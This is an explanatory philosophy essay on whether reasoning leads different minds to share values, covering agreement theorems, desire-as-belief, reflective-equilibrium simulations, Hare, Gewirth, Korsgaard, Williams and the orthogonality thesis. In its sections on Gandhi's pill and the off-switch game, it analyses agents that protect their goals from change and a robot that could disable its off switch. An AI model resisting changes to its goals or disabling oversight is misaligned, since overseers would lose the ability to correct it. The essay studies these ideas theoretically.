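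Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, applies an agreement theorem to humans and AI systems with different priors. He proves that they can reach approximate agreement with high probability, although the number of messages his method requires grows with the number of possible situations. But his agents are estimating how well things will go by a measure they already share. If the human and the machine had different measures, agreeing perfectly on how well things would go by each one would still leave them in the position of the two agents above.

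A moral realist might apply the theorem directly to moral claims. On this view, "Executions are wrong" is either true or false, so Anna and Ben can give it a probability, and if they had the same prior they could not agree to disagree about it. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem helps the realist less, because it requires evidence that eventually settles the question, and it is hard to say what observation would settle whether executions are wrong. Even where the theorems apply, they bring together only Anna and Ben's beliefs about right and wrong, not their desires, unless wanting something is itself a kind of belief.

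### The pill that Gandhi refuses

Agents that plan ahead also have a reason to protect their goals from change. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want anybody to be murdered. Somebody offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he takes it, he expects to murder four people on average before anybody stops him. His present utility function gives −1 to each murder, and the pill would change this to +1.

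| Choice | Expected murders | Expected utility by his present goal | Expected utility by the goal the pill would give him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the pill | 4 | −4 | +4 |

Gandhi chooses before he takes the pill, so he judges it by his present goal and refuses, even though his future self would be delighted with the result. The same reasoning applies to bad goals. A man who had already taken the pill would refuse the antidote, just as the paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. If an agent could foresee that a moral argument would change its ultimate goal, it would have the same reason to avoid hearing it.

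But a mind won't necessarily preserve its goals. Someone could give Gandhi the pill without his knowledge. He would also take it willingly if that were the only way to save ten other people, because a net gain of six lives serves his present goal. The calculation describes an agent that foresees the change, controls whether it happens and judges it by what it wants now. Only experiments can show how closely real AI systems resemble such an agent.

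### Goals that reasoning can change

The calculation also needs a definite goal to start from, and some agents do not have one. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If he holds a cup of tea, he will pay a penny to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to get his tea back. No utility function fits these preferences, since tea would need a higher number than itself. Pointing this out might well lead him to change one of them. But he could restore consistency by reversing any one of the three, and another man with the same preferences might reverse a different one. Reasoning would then have changed what both men wanted without bringing them to agree.

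Other agents have a definite goal but do not know everything about it. Nayebi describes the off-switch game, in which a robot can leave its off switch working or disable it. The robot is trying to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.6 chance that its plan would be worth +1 to her and a 0.4 chance that it would be worth −1. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it waits, and she knows what she wants and stops only bad plans, the expected utility is 0.6. So it should wait and learn from what she does. A robot that was already sure of her wishes would gain nothing by waiting. The uncertain robot's goal of doing what the human wants stays the same as it learns, though from the outside its values may seem to be changing.

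For anyone who hopes that reasoning leads to good values, the most promising exception is an agent whose goal is to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If it became convinced that eating meat was wrong, it would stop wanting to eat meat. It would also take a pill that replaced its moral opinions with more accurate ones. Two such agents who had a common prior and meant the same thing by "right" could use Aumann's theorem to reach the same moral opinions and act on them.

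All of this depends on the goals the agent starts with. A paperclip maximiser might become an expert on what is right and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. It also depends on whether anything is right independently of what anybody thinks. If nothing is, the agent's search for what is right will either fail or end with something its makers happened to build in.

### Could desires be beliefs about what is good?

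This agent may be less unusual than it seems. Some philosophers who reject Hume's account of motivation think that wanting something is the same as believing it is good. If they are right, evidence about what is good would change anyone's desires. Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, contrast this view with Hume's, which treats beliefs and desires as distinct.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute a precise version of the anti-Humean view in papers published in 1988 and 1996. Let A be the statement "Ben signs a petition against executions", and let G be the statement "it would be good for Ben to sign". Write C(G) for the probability Ben gives to G, C(G | A) for the probability he gives to G supposing that A is true, and V(A) for how much he wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that V(A) = C(G) for any rational Ben, whatever he has learned.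 Lewis's argument then runs as follows:

1. Ben works out V(A) by supposing that A is true and asking how good things would be. So actually learning that A is true should not change V(A). This assumption is known as Invariance.
2. By the thesis, learning A should not change his probability for G either. So C(G | A) = C(G).
3. The same must hold after he learns anything else. Suppose he learns only that at least one of A and G is true. His probability for G rises to C(G) ÷ C(A or G), provided that he was not already certain of "A or G" and gave G some chance.
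4. But his probability for G supposing A does not rise. If A is true, "A or G" tells him nothing more. So the two probabilities in step 2 are no longer equal, which contradicts the thesis.

For example, suppose Ben initially gives A and G a probability of 1/2 each and regards them as independent. The chance that at least one is true is 3/4. When he learns that at least one is true, C(G) rises from 1/2 to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, while C(G | A) stays at 1/2. The thesis then requires his desire to sign to have strength 2/3, but Invariance requires it to have strength 1/2.

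Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, answered that nobody needed to accept the thesis. He thinks a rational person wants something as much as its expected goodness, which is the goodness of each way it could turn out, weighted by probability. In the example, if signing has a goodness of 1 when G is true and 0 when G is false, its expected goodness, supposing that Ben signs, is 1/2 both before and after he learns "A or G", so there is no contradiction. Broome holds that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept this principle. If so, it cannot settle whether everybody would end up wanting the same things, because people may disagree about how good each outcome is. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, challenges the principle itself, presenting a proof that it conflicts with three other reasonable conditions in all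 but trivial cases.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, look for a way around Lewis's proof by treating "good" as partly like "here", which refers to different places depending on who says it and where. If what counts as good for Ben depends partly on his own state of mind, then "it would be good for Ben to sign" may be a different claim after he learns something, but the proof treats it as the same claim throughout. They argue that several ethical theories already understand "good" or "right" this way. This may well rescue the link between desire and belief. But it is awkward for anyone who hopes the link will bring minds together, because Anna and Ben could both believe that signing is "good" without agreeing about anything.

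Bradley and List instead separate statements about value from statements about other facts, and argue that the thesis can then be consistent with Invariance. This matters for the proof above because "A or G" mixes the two. Invariance is also open to doubt. In the usual version of the decision theory that Lewis used, V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true, and once Ben knows A, learning it is neither welcome nor unwelcome. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) shows that Invariance is inconsistent with this version of the theory, but also refutes a class of desire-as-belief theses without assuming Invariance.

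Lewis's theorem rules out a simple equation between desire and belief, given assumptions that his critics have good grounds to question. It leaves open whether evidence can change what people ultimately want. Refuting the theorem would not show that all minds converge, since minds with different priors about what is good could still draw different lessons from the same evidence.

### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

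Most people reason about ethics by comparing their opinions about particular cases with their general principles and revising one or the other when they clash, rather than by maximising a utility function. They reach reflective equilibrium when everything fits together. This reasoning can overturn any opinion, however basic, so it seems more likely to lead to shared values than expected-utility calculations with fixed goals. Critics have long objected that people who start with different views will still disagree at the end.

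Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this complaint with a computer model. Each simulated agent starts with a set of opinions, and a fixed list of valid arguments connects the available statements. For instance, an agent might think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but must not push a man in front of it to save the five. The principle "let five die if saving them requires killing one" supports the second opinion and conflicts with the first. The agent alternately picks the best principles for its current opinions and the best opinions for its current principles, until neither changes. "Best" means the highest weighted total of three scores:

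- how well the principles account for the opinions (weight 0.55)
- how much a few simple principles imply (0.35)
- how close the opinions are to those the agent started with (0.10)

Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each concerning seven statements with no particular content, and gave each set two random starting points. He counted an agent as successful only if it reached the highest possible total and its principles implied exactly the opinions it held. An agent sometimes had to break a tie at random, so a single starting point could lead to several results. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one successful result. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one successful result, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) the two results were the same.

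Many of the other agents moved closer together without meeting. Only 7% of the pairs Freivogel compared began with opinions that could be combined without contradiction, and 31% finished that way. He also repeated the simulations with different weights:

| Weight on fit | Weight on simple, far-reaching principles | Weight on starting opinions | Pairs with the same result | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end |
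|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |

Freivogel attributes this agreement to the search for simple, far-reaching principles. The table only partly supports this. Agents that cared least about such principles did agree least, but they were also the most attached to their starting opinions. Among the three sets of agents with a weight of 0.10 on starting opinions, raising the weight on simple principles from 0.20 to 0.35 made identical results slightly rarer and left final compatibility unchanged. Only the increase to 0.55 made a clear difference.

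In a further experiment, he took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a successful equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria, so reflection eliminated most of the ways of being consistent. Yet in all 30 cases, whenever one equilibrium included a statement, another included its negation. This resembles, on a small scale, the opposite-mind claim, since any opinion that reflection supports from one starting point is one it opposes from another.

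These agents are much simpler than people. They consider seven meaningless statements, already accept the same arguments, give the same weight to each consideration and never speak to each other. Freivogel expects that realistic cases, with a hundred statements or more, would produce even more different results. He also suggests that agents who discovered their disagreement might revise their views further, which could increase either consensus or polarisation. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a whole community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even with many restrictions on how the members reasoned.

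## Arguments that every rational agent must share some ends

Freivogel's simulated agents often ended up disagreeing because they had started with different opinions. Several philosophers have looked for a starting point that no mind can avoid. If just using the word "ought", or acting on purpose, commits a mind to certain ends, it hardly matters what else the mind starts with. Anyone who rejected those ends would contradict themselves, like someone who accepts the axioms of geometry but denies a theorem.

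An argument like this is meant to show that rejecting certain ends is irrational. Even a sound one could still fail to bring all minds to the same ultimate goals, because a mind can contradict itself and carry on. But it would show that cruel and indifferent people are making a mistake in reasoning, which Hume denied. To show this, it can use only premises that those people already accept.

### Hare's creditor and the fanatic

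R. M. Hare, an English philosopher who taught at Oxford, thought that the meaning of moral words supplied the premises. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral judgement is a prescription. Anyone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" wants to do it more than he wants anything that conflicts with it.
2. A moral judgement is also universal. Anyone who makes it must make the same judgement about every situation of exactly the same kind, whoever occupies each position.
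3. So anyone who thinks he ought to do something to another person must want the same thing done to himself if their positions were reversed.
4. If the action is harmful, he will rarely want that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an example from Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963) in which Anna owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If Ben says only "I will put Anna in prison", there may be nothing to say to him. If he says "I ought to put Anna in prison", he must also accept that Carl ought to imprison him, and he must want Carl to do it. Hare thought the argument would still work if Ben owed nobody anything, because Ben would still have to want prison for himself in the imaginary case where he was the debtor.

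An externalist about motivation will reject the first premise and say that Ben can sincerely believe that Carl ought to imprison him without wanting Carl to do it. Hare knew that people often fail to do what they say they ought to do. He replied that some of them are psychologically unable to do it, and that others are using "ought" in a weakened sense.

Ben can also accept the whole argument and go to prison. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) gives the standard example of a Nazi so committed to his cause that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew. Hare called such people fanatics and conceded in 1963 that they could evade the argument.

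Hare later tried to close this gap, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Suppose Ben's wish to see Anna in prison has a strength of 6, and her wish to stay out has a strength of 10. Hare held that when Ben prescribes for every case of this kind, including the one in which he is Anna, he must count both wishes as though they were his own. This leaves a balance of 4 against prison. Ben could still prescribe prison only by giving his ideal extra weight because it is his, which Hare considered a kind of egoism. But if Ben's wish had a strength of 11, Hare's method would imply that Anna ought to go to prison. Enough fanatics with weaker wishes would have the same effect.

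The revised argument also needs a strong claim about imagination. Hare held that to suppose "if I were Napoleon" is already to want, within that supposition, what Napoleon wanted, other things being equal. But most people can imagine being Napoleon at Waterloo, desperate to win, and still hope that he loses. Hare answered that anyone who uses the word "I" in this way is committed to the want, but it is hard to believe that using a pronoun could make anyone want something.

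Hare accepted that anybody can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements. A paperclip maximiser can make paperclips without saying that it ought to.

### Foot on whether moral arguments must break down

Philippa Foot, another Oxford philosopher, thought that Hare had conceded too much to the dissenter long before he discussed the fanatic. Hare and the American philosopher Charles Stevenson both held that any moral argument may fail to produce agreement, even when the two sides agree about every fact. Stevenson thought that a fact supports a moral attitude for someone only if believing the fact tends to cause the attitude in him. In Hare's view, each side eventually asserts a principle that the other may deny.

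Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, asked how anybody could know this without examining the arguments. If a man heard all the evidence that the earth is round and then asked why he should believe it, we would ask how he answered the evidence, not conclude that his position was unassailable.

Foot's main example is rudeness. "Rude" is a word of condemnation, but people can't apply it to whatever they like. Behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Suppose a man agrees that pushing a stranger aside causes this kind of offence but denies that it is rude. Asked what would be rude, he says "walking slowly up to a front door". Foot concludes that he is merely using the word, not expressing an eccentric opinion about rudeness. He also can't say that the evidence has failed to produce the right feeling in him, because "evidence is not a sort of medicine". So if "this causes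 that kind of offence" is a factual statement, a factual statement can entail an evaluative one.

Foot thought that moral words were tied in a similar way to harm, benefit and importance. Hare had imagined a man who says that torture is permissible, and Foot asked how this man would answer the objection that torture harms people. She thought he couldn't choose what counts as harm. If he counts only harm to himself, he has left the discussion, like a committee member who recommends a plan as "the best thing to do" and later explains that he meant best for him. In her view, a rule against looking at hedgehogs by moonlight isn't a moral rule if its followers admit it is pointless. Foot still counted Nietzsche as a moralist, although he wanted to increase suffering, because he tried to justify suffering by connecting it with strength and individuality.

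Foot's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that both sides of every moral dispute can defend themselves equally well. By Foot's standard, a mind that values cruelty for its own sake, and has nothing to say in favour of it, has no moral opinion, so it would be wrong to describe that mind as holding the opposite moral opinion to ours.

But the agent still values cruelty. Foot accepted that someone who did not want to treat harm as a reason could give up moral language altogether, just as someone could refuse to discuss etiquette. The Space Cannibals might even learn to use "wrong" correctly, agree that murder is wrong because of the harm it does, and keep murdering people. Foot later argued in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that a man who sees no reason to obey morality may be a villain without being inconsistent.

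### Gewirth's step from "I must have" to "I have a right"

Giving up moral language is easy compared with giving up action. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth therefore began with action, in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He tried to show that anyone who does anything on purpose must, on pain of contradiction, accept that all agents have certain rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the reasoning from the agent's own point of view, in roughly these steps:

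1. I act for some purpose, which I regard as good, in the sense of worth achieving.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve my purposes, whatever they are. They are therefore necessary goods for me.
3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people should not interfere with my freedom and well-being. In other words, I have a right to them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes. So every agent has it.

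"Good" in the first step has no moral meaning, and a burglar regards a successful burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, food, and things such as education that make a person more capable of acting.

Gewirth defends the fifth step against an agent who wants to keep the right for his own group. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), an ethics course handout, summarizes his reasoning. Suppose Ben claims that he has the right only because he is an American. Then he would lack the right if he were not an American, although he would still be an agent and would still have to claim it. So he must have the right because he is an agent, and Anna is an agent too.

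Most of the dispute concerns the move to a right in the fourth step. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, defends it by supposing that an agent denies having the right:

- If I have no right to freedom and well-being, it is not the case that other people ought to leave them alone.
- Then other people may take them away.
- Then it is permissible that I do not have them.
- But this contradicts "I must have freedom and well-being".

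The philosopher Martin Golding replied that an amoral agent could avoid the contradiction by neither claiming the right nor denying it. Such an agent wants his freedom and will fight for it, but he does not think in terms of rights and permissions.

Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, developed a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He accepted that agents do not want others to frustrate them, and so generally want freedom. He also accepted that if being an agent were enough to give Anna a right, it would be enough to give Ben one. He objected to the earlier step, in which Anna claims the right. When a legal code does not mention an activity, that may mean the activity is permitted, but where there is no law, nothing is permitted or forbidden. Williams quotes the German egoist Max Stirner, who says of an attacking tiger, "I defend against him not my right,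 but myself."

Williams grants that Anna must regard Ben's demand for freedom as reasonable, meaning that it makes sense for Ben to want freedom. If the two of them were bidding for the same house, Anna would need Ben to drop out, and she could see that Ben needed her to drop out for the same reason. She could still bid again without being inconsistent.

Gewirth had anticipated the amoralist and answered that even an amoralist needs the word "ought". If something threatens his life and he can escape only by running, he must think "I ought to run". Gewirth then argues that the amoralist must also think "I ought to be free to run", and therefore "other people ought not to stop me". Gewirth calls these judgements prudential because they rest only on the agent's own interests.

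Suppose, though, that the man is an escaped prisoner. He ought to run, in the prudential sense, and it would suit him if the guards fell asleep, but it does not follow that they have any reason to. If "the guards ought not to stop me" means that they have a reason to let him go, nothing the prisoner has said so far commits him to it. If it means only that he needs them to let him go, he must accept it, but then the fifth step shows only that every agent needs other agents not to interfere. The argument seems to require the weaker meaning when the prisoner accepts the claim and the stronger one when he applies it to everyone else.

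Gewirth would reply that from the prisoner's standpoint he is owed his freedom, and that slaves have often claimed a right to freedom even when their masters recognised no such right. They have, but most people who admire those slaves already think that the slaves were morally entitled to freedom. Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, defends Gewirth but still reports "widespread scepticism" about the argument.

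If Gewirth were right, his conclusion would be unusually useful for convergence, because agreement between minds requires only that they all accept the same claim. He argues that every rational agent must believe that all agents have rights, but not that they do have them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article acknowledges. A moral realist might want him to show that the rights exist, but convergence doesn't require it. Agents who accepted these rights could still have different terminal values. A rational paperclip maximiser, for example, would have to respect other agents' freedom and well-being, but its ultimate goal could still be to make paperclips.

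### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, begins with reflection. An animal that feels an urge to run simply runs. A person can notice the urge and ask whether it is a reason to run. Korsgaard's text leaves the exact form of her argument unclear. The first three steps below follow the reconstruction in *Valuing humanity*:

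1. Because people reflect, they need what seem to them to be reasons before they can act.
2. Something can be a reason for Anna to visit her mother only if the visit seems valuable to her.
3. The visit can seem valuable to her only because of some way in which she identifies herself, for example as a daughter. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
4. Anna might stop caring about being a daughter, but if she had no practical identity at all, she would have no reasons to do anything.
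5. She needs a practical identity because she is human, meaning a creature that has to reflect and find reasons.
6. So if she treats anything as a reason, she must value her own humanity.
7. Reasons are not private to the person who has them. So she must value other people's humanity too.

According to Kerstein (2020) in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity*, Korsgaard holds that the alternative to valuing humanity is complete practical scepticism, the view that nobody has a reason to do anything. Few people will accept that view, and anyone who did would find it hard to explain even everyday actions such as getting dressed.

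But the dissenter can object earlier, at the sixth step, which infers that Anna must value something because it makes her valuing possible. In general this inference fails. A man with diabetes values insulin only because he has diabetes, and he does not value the diabetes. Korsgaard can reply that diabetes merely makes insulin useful, whereas people treat their ends as worth pursuing. She restates the idea in *Valuing Our Humanity*, saying that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, "we express the value we necessarily place upon ourselves". A dissenter can deny that he treats anything as good absolutely. He may also think that his sister's life matters because of her, whatever value he puts on himself.

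Suppose Anna does have to value her own humanity. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone will not make her value Ben's, because she could accept that his humanity matters to him as hers matters to her. Korsgaard therefore borrows an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that nobody could have a language whose words referred to things that only he could know. She thinks that reasons, like meanings, must be something people can share. But someone can understand a reason without adopting it. Anna expects Ben to bid for the house because she understands why he wants it.

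The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different problem in a reply to Korsgaard's lectures. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The man reflects, has a practical identity, and feels obliged to carry out a killing when he would rather not, so the first four steps all apply to him. Korsgaard answered that his obligation is real in a sense, but if he reflected further he would discover the value of humanity and give up his role. This answer depends on the sixth and seventh steps, since reflection alone does not seem to favour a decent man over the gangster.

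Williams explains why reflection leads to agreement about facts more readily than about what to do. If Anna and Ben each ask whether strontium is a metal, they are asking the same question about strontium, and if both answer correctly, their answers agree. When Anna asks "What shall I do?", the answer will be an action of hers, caused partly by her own desires. She can step back from a desire and examine it, but she still has her desires when she does so, and stepping back does not commit her to harmony with whatever Ben decides. A Kantian might object that practical questions also have correct answers that are the same for everybody. That may be true, but the dissenter has not agreed to it, and it does not follow from the fact that people reflect.

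### The husband who does not care

Williams also defended reasons internalism, the view that a person's reasons depend on their existing motives, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). On this view, a person's reasons can differ from what they want at the moment. In one of his examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He wants to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to, because he would not want it if he knew what it was. Sound deliberation can also involve imagination. Someone who vividly imagines the effect of an unkind remark may discover that they do not want to make it.

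In a later essay, Williams described a man who treats his wife badly. Told that he has a reason to be nicer to her, the man asks what it is. The answer "Because she is your wife" doesn't move him, and neither does any other. He has no relevant false beliefs, and thinking carefully about what he cares about would not lead him to treat her better. Williams was willing to call this man selfish and brutal, but denied that he had a reason to change.

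If Williams is right, some arguments against cruelty lack rational force for some people. The husband would be like the possible mind that no argument moves, except that he would not be reasoning badly when he failed to respond. Williams's opponents reply that the wife's suffering gives the husband a reason whether he cares or not, and that he is bad at seeing reasons as some people are bad at hearing high notes. Williams would ask what the word "reason" adds to the criticisms he has already made of the husband.

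In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Korsgaard found a gap in Williams's argument. She granted that a reason must be able to motivate a rational person. But whether sound deliberation could move the husband depends on what sound deliberation includes. If it includes a principle of respect for other people, as Kant thought, then the husband has a reason to be kinder and is deliberating badly. Reasons internalism therefore does not refute Gewirth or Korsgaard, but they still need to show that sound deliberation includes more than the husband admits.

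### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard pressed this demand in *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. He imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula makes no factual mistakes, plans well and has no conflicting desires that reflection would expose. He values his own freedom if he needs it to torture people. He knows that his victims value theirs, and knowing this helps him hurt them.

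Korsgaard can fairly object that Gibbard has assumed what he needs to prove. She thinks Caligula would be incoherent, so calling him "ideally coherent" does not show that such a man is possible. The example is still useful because, to answer it, she must identify two things Caligula believes or wants that conflict. If every conflict she proposes involves a premise such as "my victims' reasons are also reasons for me", he can reject that premise without changing anything else.

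Derek Parfit, an English philosopher, thought that some desires were irrational even when they conflicted with nothing. His best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anybody. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mild one on Wednesday, even though he knows that the pain will be just as real and that it will happen to him. Parfit thought this preference was obviously irrational, since the day of the week makes no difference to how bad the pain will be.

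Many readers agree, and their reaction counts against the view that desires can go wrong only through inconsistency or false belief. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man. She calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics" and argues that philosophers judge them too quickly from descriptions a few lines long. Readers fill the gaps with ordinary human psychology, picturing a man who dreads pain, will regret his choice and cares about his plans for the rest of the week. That man has plenty of reasons to choose Wednesday, all based on things he already cares about. To test Parfit's claim, we would have to imagine a man who has none of these concerns whenever he makes the choice. He would be much more alien than the man readers picture, and it is less clear that he would be making a mistake.

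Street takes the same view of Caligula. She holds that if he really is coherent, he has a reason to torture people, and everybody else has excellent reasons to stop him. Many philosophers think this refutes her theory. It is at least a disadvantage of the theory, though accepting it would leave the victims no worse off in practice, because telling a coherent Caligula that he has reasons to be kind would not stop him.

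Even if Parfit is right about the Tuesday example, he has established very little agreement between people about ends. A rule against ignoring one's own pain on particular days would require Caligula to look after himself every day, but it would not require him to spare anyone else.

### Why be an agent?

Constitutivists offer another argument that some norms bind even Caligula. They hold that these norms apply to every agent because following them, or at least trying to, is part of what makes someone an agent. Chess is a rough comparison. Someone who moves the pieces at random and has no interest in checkmate isn't playing chess at all. If action likewise has a built-in aim, anyone who acts already has that aim. In *The Predicament of Temporality*, Bagnoli describes a version of this idea in Kant, for whom the standard of reason helps make a person a single agent across time. Korsgaard develops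 the idea in her later work, arguing that people make themselves into unified agents when they act.

The philosopher David Enoch replied in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if nobody counts as an agent without aiming at unity, or at whatever else the constitutivist proposes, Enoch imagines someone asking why he should be an agent. This person would be content to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that aim. Shmagents have desires, form plans and move their bodies, but what they do is not strictly "action". If agency is only a matter of meeting a definition, it is hard to see why anyone should care about meeting it. Similarly, the rules of chess make checkmate the aim of the game, but someone with no reason to play has no reason to pursue it.

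Constitutivists answer that agency differs from chess because nobody can opt out of it. Luca Ferrero set out this reply in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). A person can weigh chess against other activities without playing it, but he cannot consider giving up agency without weighing reasons and deciding what to do, which is what agents do. Even if he decides to end his life, he decides as an agent. So the shmagent who asks Enoch's question becomes an agent by asking it.

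This works against someone who asks for a reason. But Enoch thinks that being unable to leave an activity does not by itself give anyone a reason to care about its aims. If a man somehow could not stop playing chess, he might still see no point in winning. The constitutivist will reply that the man can judge chess by his other concerns, while no one can judge agency from outside it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this difference answers Enoch's objection.

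A shmagent also does not have to ask anything. A paperclip maximiser might form beliefs and act on its goal without ever wondering whether it had a good reason to make paperclips or trying to unify itself. Ferrero's reply would not apply to it, because the reply works only on minds that ask for reasons. A constitutivist can say that such a machine does not really act, but that would be a decision about how to use the word "act" and would not stop the machine from making paperclips.

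The more a constitutivist requires for agency, the easier it is to find a capable mind that lacks it. If agency requires only taking effective means to one's ends and avoiding contradictory plans, it is very hard to escape, since a mind that did neither would achieve almost nothing. These norms give the man who paid three pennies to get his own cup of tea back a reason to revise his preferences, but Caligula can satisfy them completely. If agency also requires respect for everyone's humanity, Caligula fails the requirement but can still pursue his ends very effectively.

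Some constitutivists look for an aim in between. David Velleman, an American philosopher, proposes that agents aim to make sense of what they do. He thinks this pushes people somewhat towards a shared and roughly moral way of life, because people understand themselves more easily among others who understand them. He does not claim that it guarantees morality, and a gangster whose friends are all gangsters may make complete sense to himself.

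Williams's modest starting point, that every agent wants not to be frustrated, is more secure than any conclusion Gewirth or Korsgaard draws. But agents who share this want can still want different outcomes, as when Caligula wants to be free to torture his prisoner and the prisoner wants to be free to leave.

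## What a mind that cannot be persuaded shows about moral truth

Suppose a coherent Caligula could know every relevant fact and still see nothing wrong with murder. That alone wouldn't show that murder isn't really wrong, or that its wrongness is only a matter of how human beings happen to feel. Either conclusion needs a further premise about what a moral truth would have to be like.

### The premise that moral truth must move everyone

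The argument against moral realism runs roughly as follows:

1. Some possible mind is intelligent, knows every relevant fact and reasons well, but would never accept that murder is wrong or become less willing to kill.
2. If murder really were wrong, this truth would move every mind that understood it.
3. So murder is not really wrong.

The argument works just as well with other examples in place of murder, so it threatens every moral truth. Arbital calls the second premise "universalist moral internalism". It is much stronger than motivational internalism, which applies only to people who have already made a moral judgement. A motivational internalist can say that Caligula has never sincerely judged anything to be wrong, and that his victims are right about him. On the universalist view, he couldn't stay that way once he understood what he was doing.

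The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted something close to this premise in *Ethics* (1977). He thought that anyone acquainted with an objective good would pursue it, whatever they had wanted before. Since he could find nothing in the universe with this power, he concluded that there are no objective values.

A moral argument can be unselfish without persuading everybody. "Your prisoner is in agony" does not appeal to the speaker's interests, and Caligula can still ignore it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the intuition behind the premise. If somebody rejects a moral argument without making a clear mistake, it seems the argument must have relied on a private or selfish interest. For example, when Ben tells Anna to give up her seat because he wants it, she can fairly answer that this is his reason and not hers.

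### Six ways out

The premise conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, and Arbital lists six ways to resolve the conflict, using the paperclip maximiser as its example. One is to suppose there is a hidden flaw in the argument that such a machine is possible. There may be one, but somebody has to find it. Another is to predict that the machine would be less capable than one with better goals, perhaps because whatever stopped it from seeing that paperclips are pointless would also make it a worse engineer. This is a claim about what engineers can build, so they could refute it by building a paperclip maximiser that is just as capable.

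Two of the responses depend on how we use words. We could refuse to call the machine intelligent, even while it surrounds a star with solar collectors. Or we could say that it doesn't truly understand what is right, even though it predicts everything people will say on the subject. The second response deserves more consideration than Arbital gives it, because a colour-blind scientist might predict which apples people will call red and still be missing something about red. But if the only sign that the machine lacks understanding is that it keeps making paperclips, then "understands" just means "is moved by", and the premise that moral truths move every mind that understands them becomes true by definition.

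Somebody could also keep the premise that moral truths must persuade every mind, and agree with Mackie that there are none. Arbital objects that this position undermines itself, because the demand for universal persuasion does not persuade every mind. A paperclip maximiser, for example, doesn't care whether a standard has to persuade everybody. This does not refute Mackie, who was making a claim about what people mean by moral words and didn't need to convince a machine. But nihilism can't persuade every mind either, which matters to anyone who gives up morality because it can't.

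Arbital favours the remaining option, which is to give up the premise. On this view, the paperclip maximiser's behaviour is not evidence about right and wrong, because it chooses what to do by answering factual questions, such as how many paperclips would result from melting down a bridge. If it turns a man into paperclips, it has not concluded that his life is worth little, because it never considered what his life is worth. However intelligent it is, it doesn't work out which goals are justified, so its failure to choose kindness over paperclips is no evidence that the two goals are equally justified.

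This is convincing for paperclip maximisers, but less so for a mind that does ask what is justified, thinks about it carefully, and reaches a different answer from ours.

### What different theories stake on agreement

The existence of a mind that cannot be persuaded would count much more strongly against some theories than against others. In *The Journal of Ethics*, the philosopher Hassan uses the name "Convergence Thesis" for the claim that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts. He cites thirteen works that argue for it, including books by Mackie, Williams and Korsgaard. The thesis requires less than universalist moral internalism does, because people could agree about what is right without all wanting to do it.

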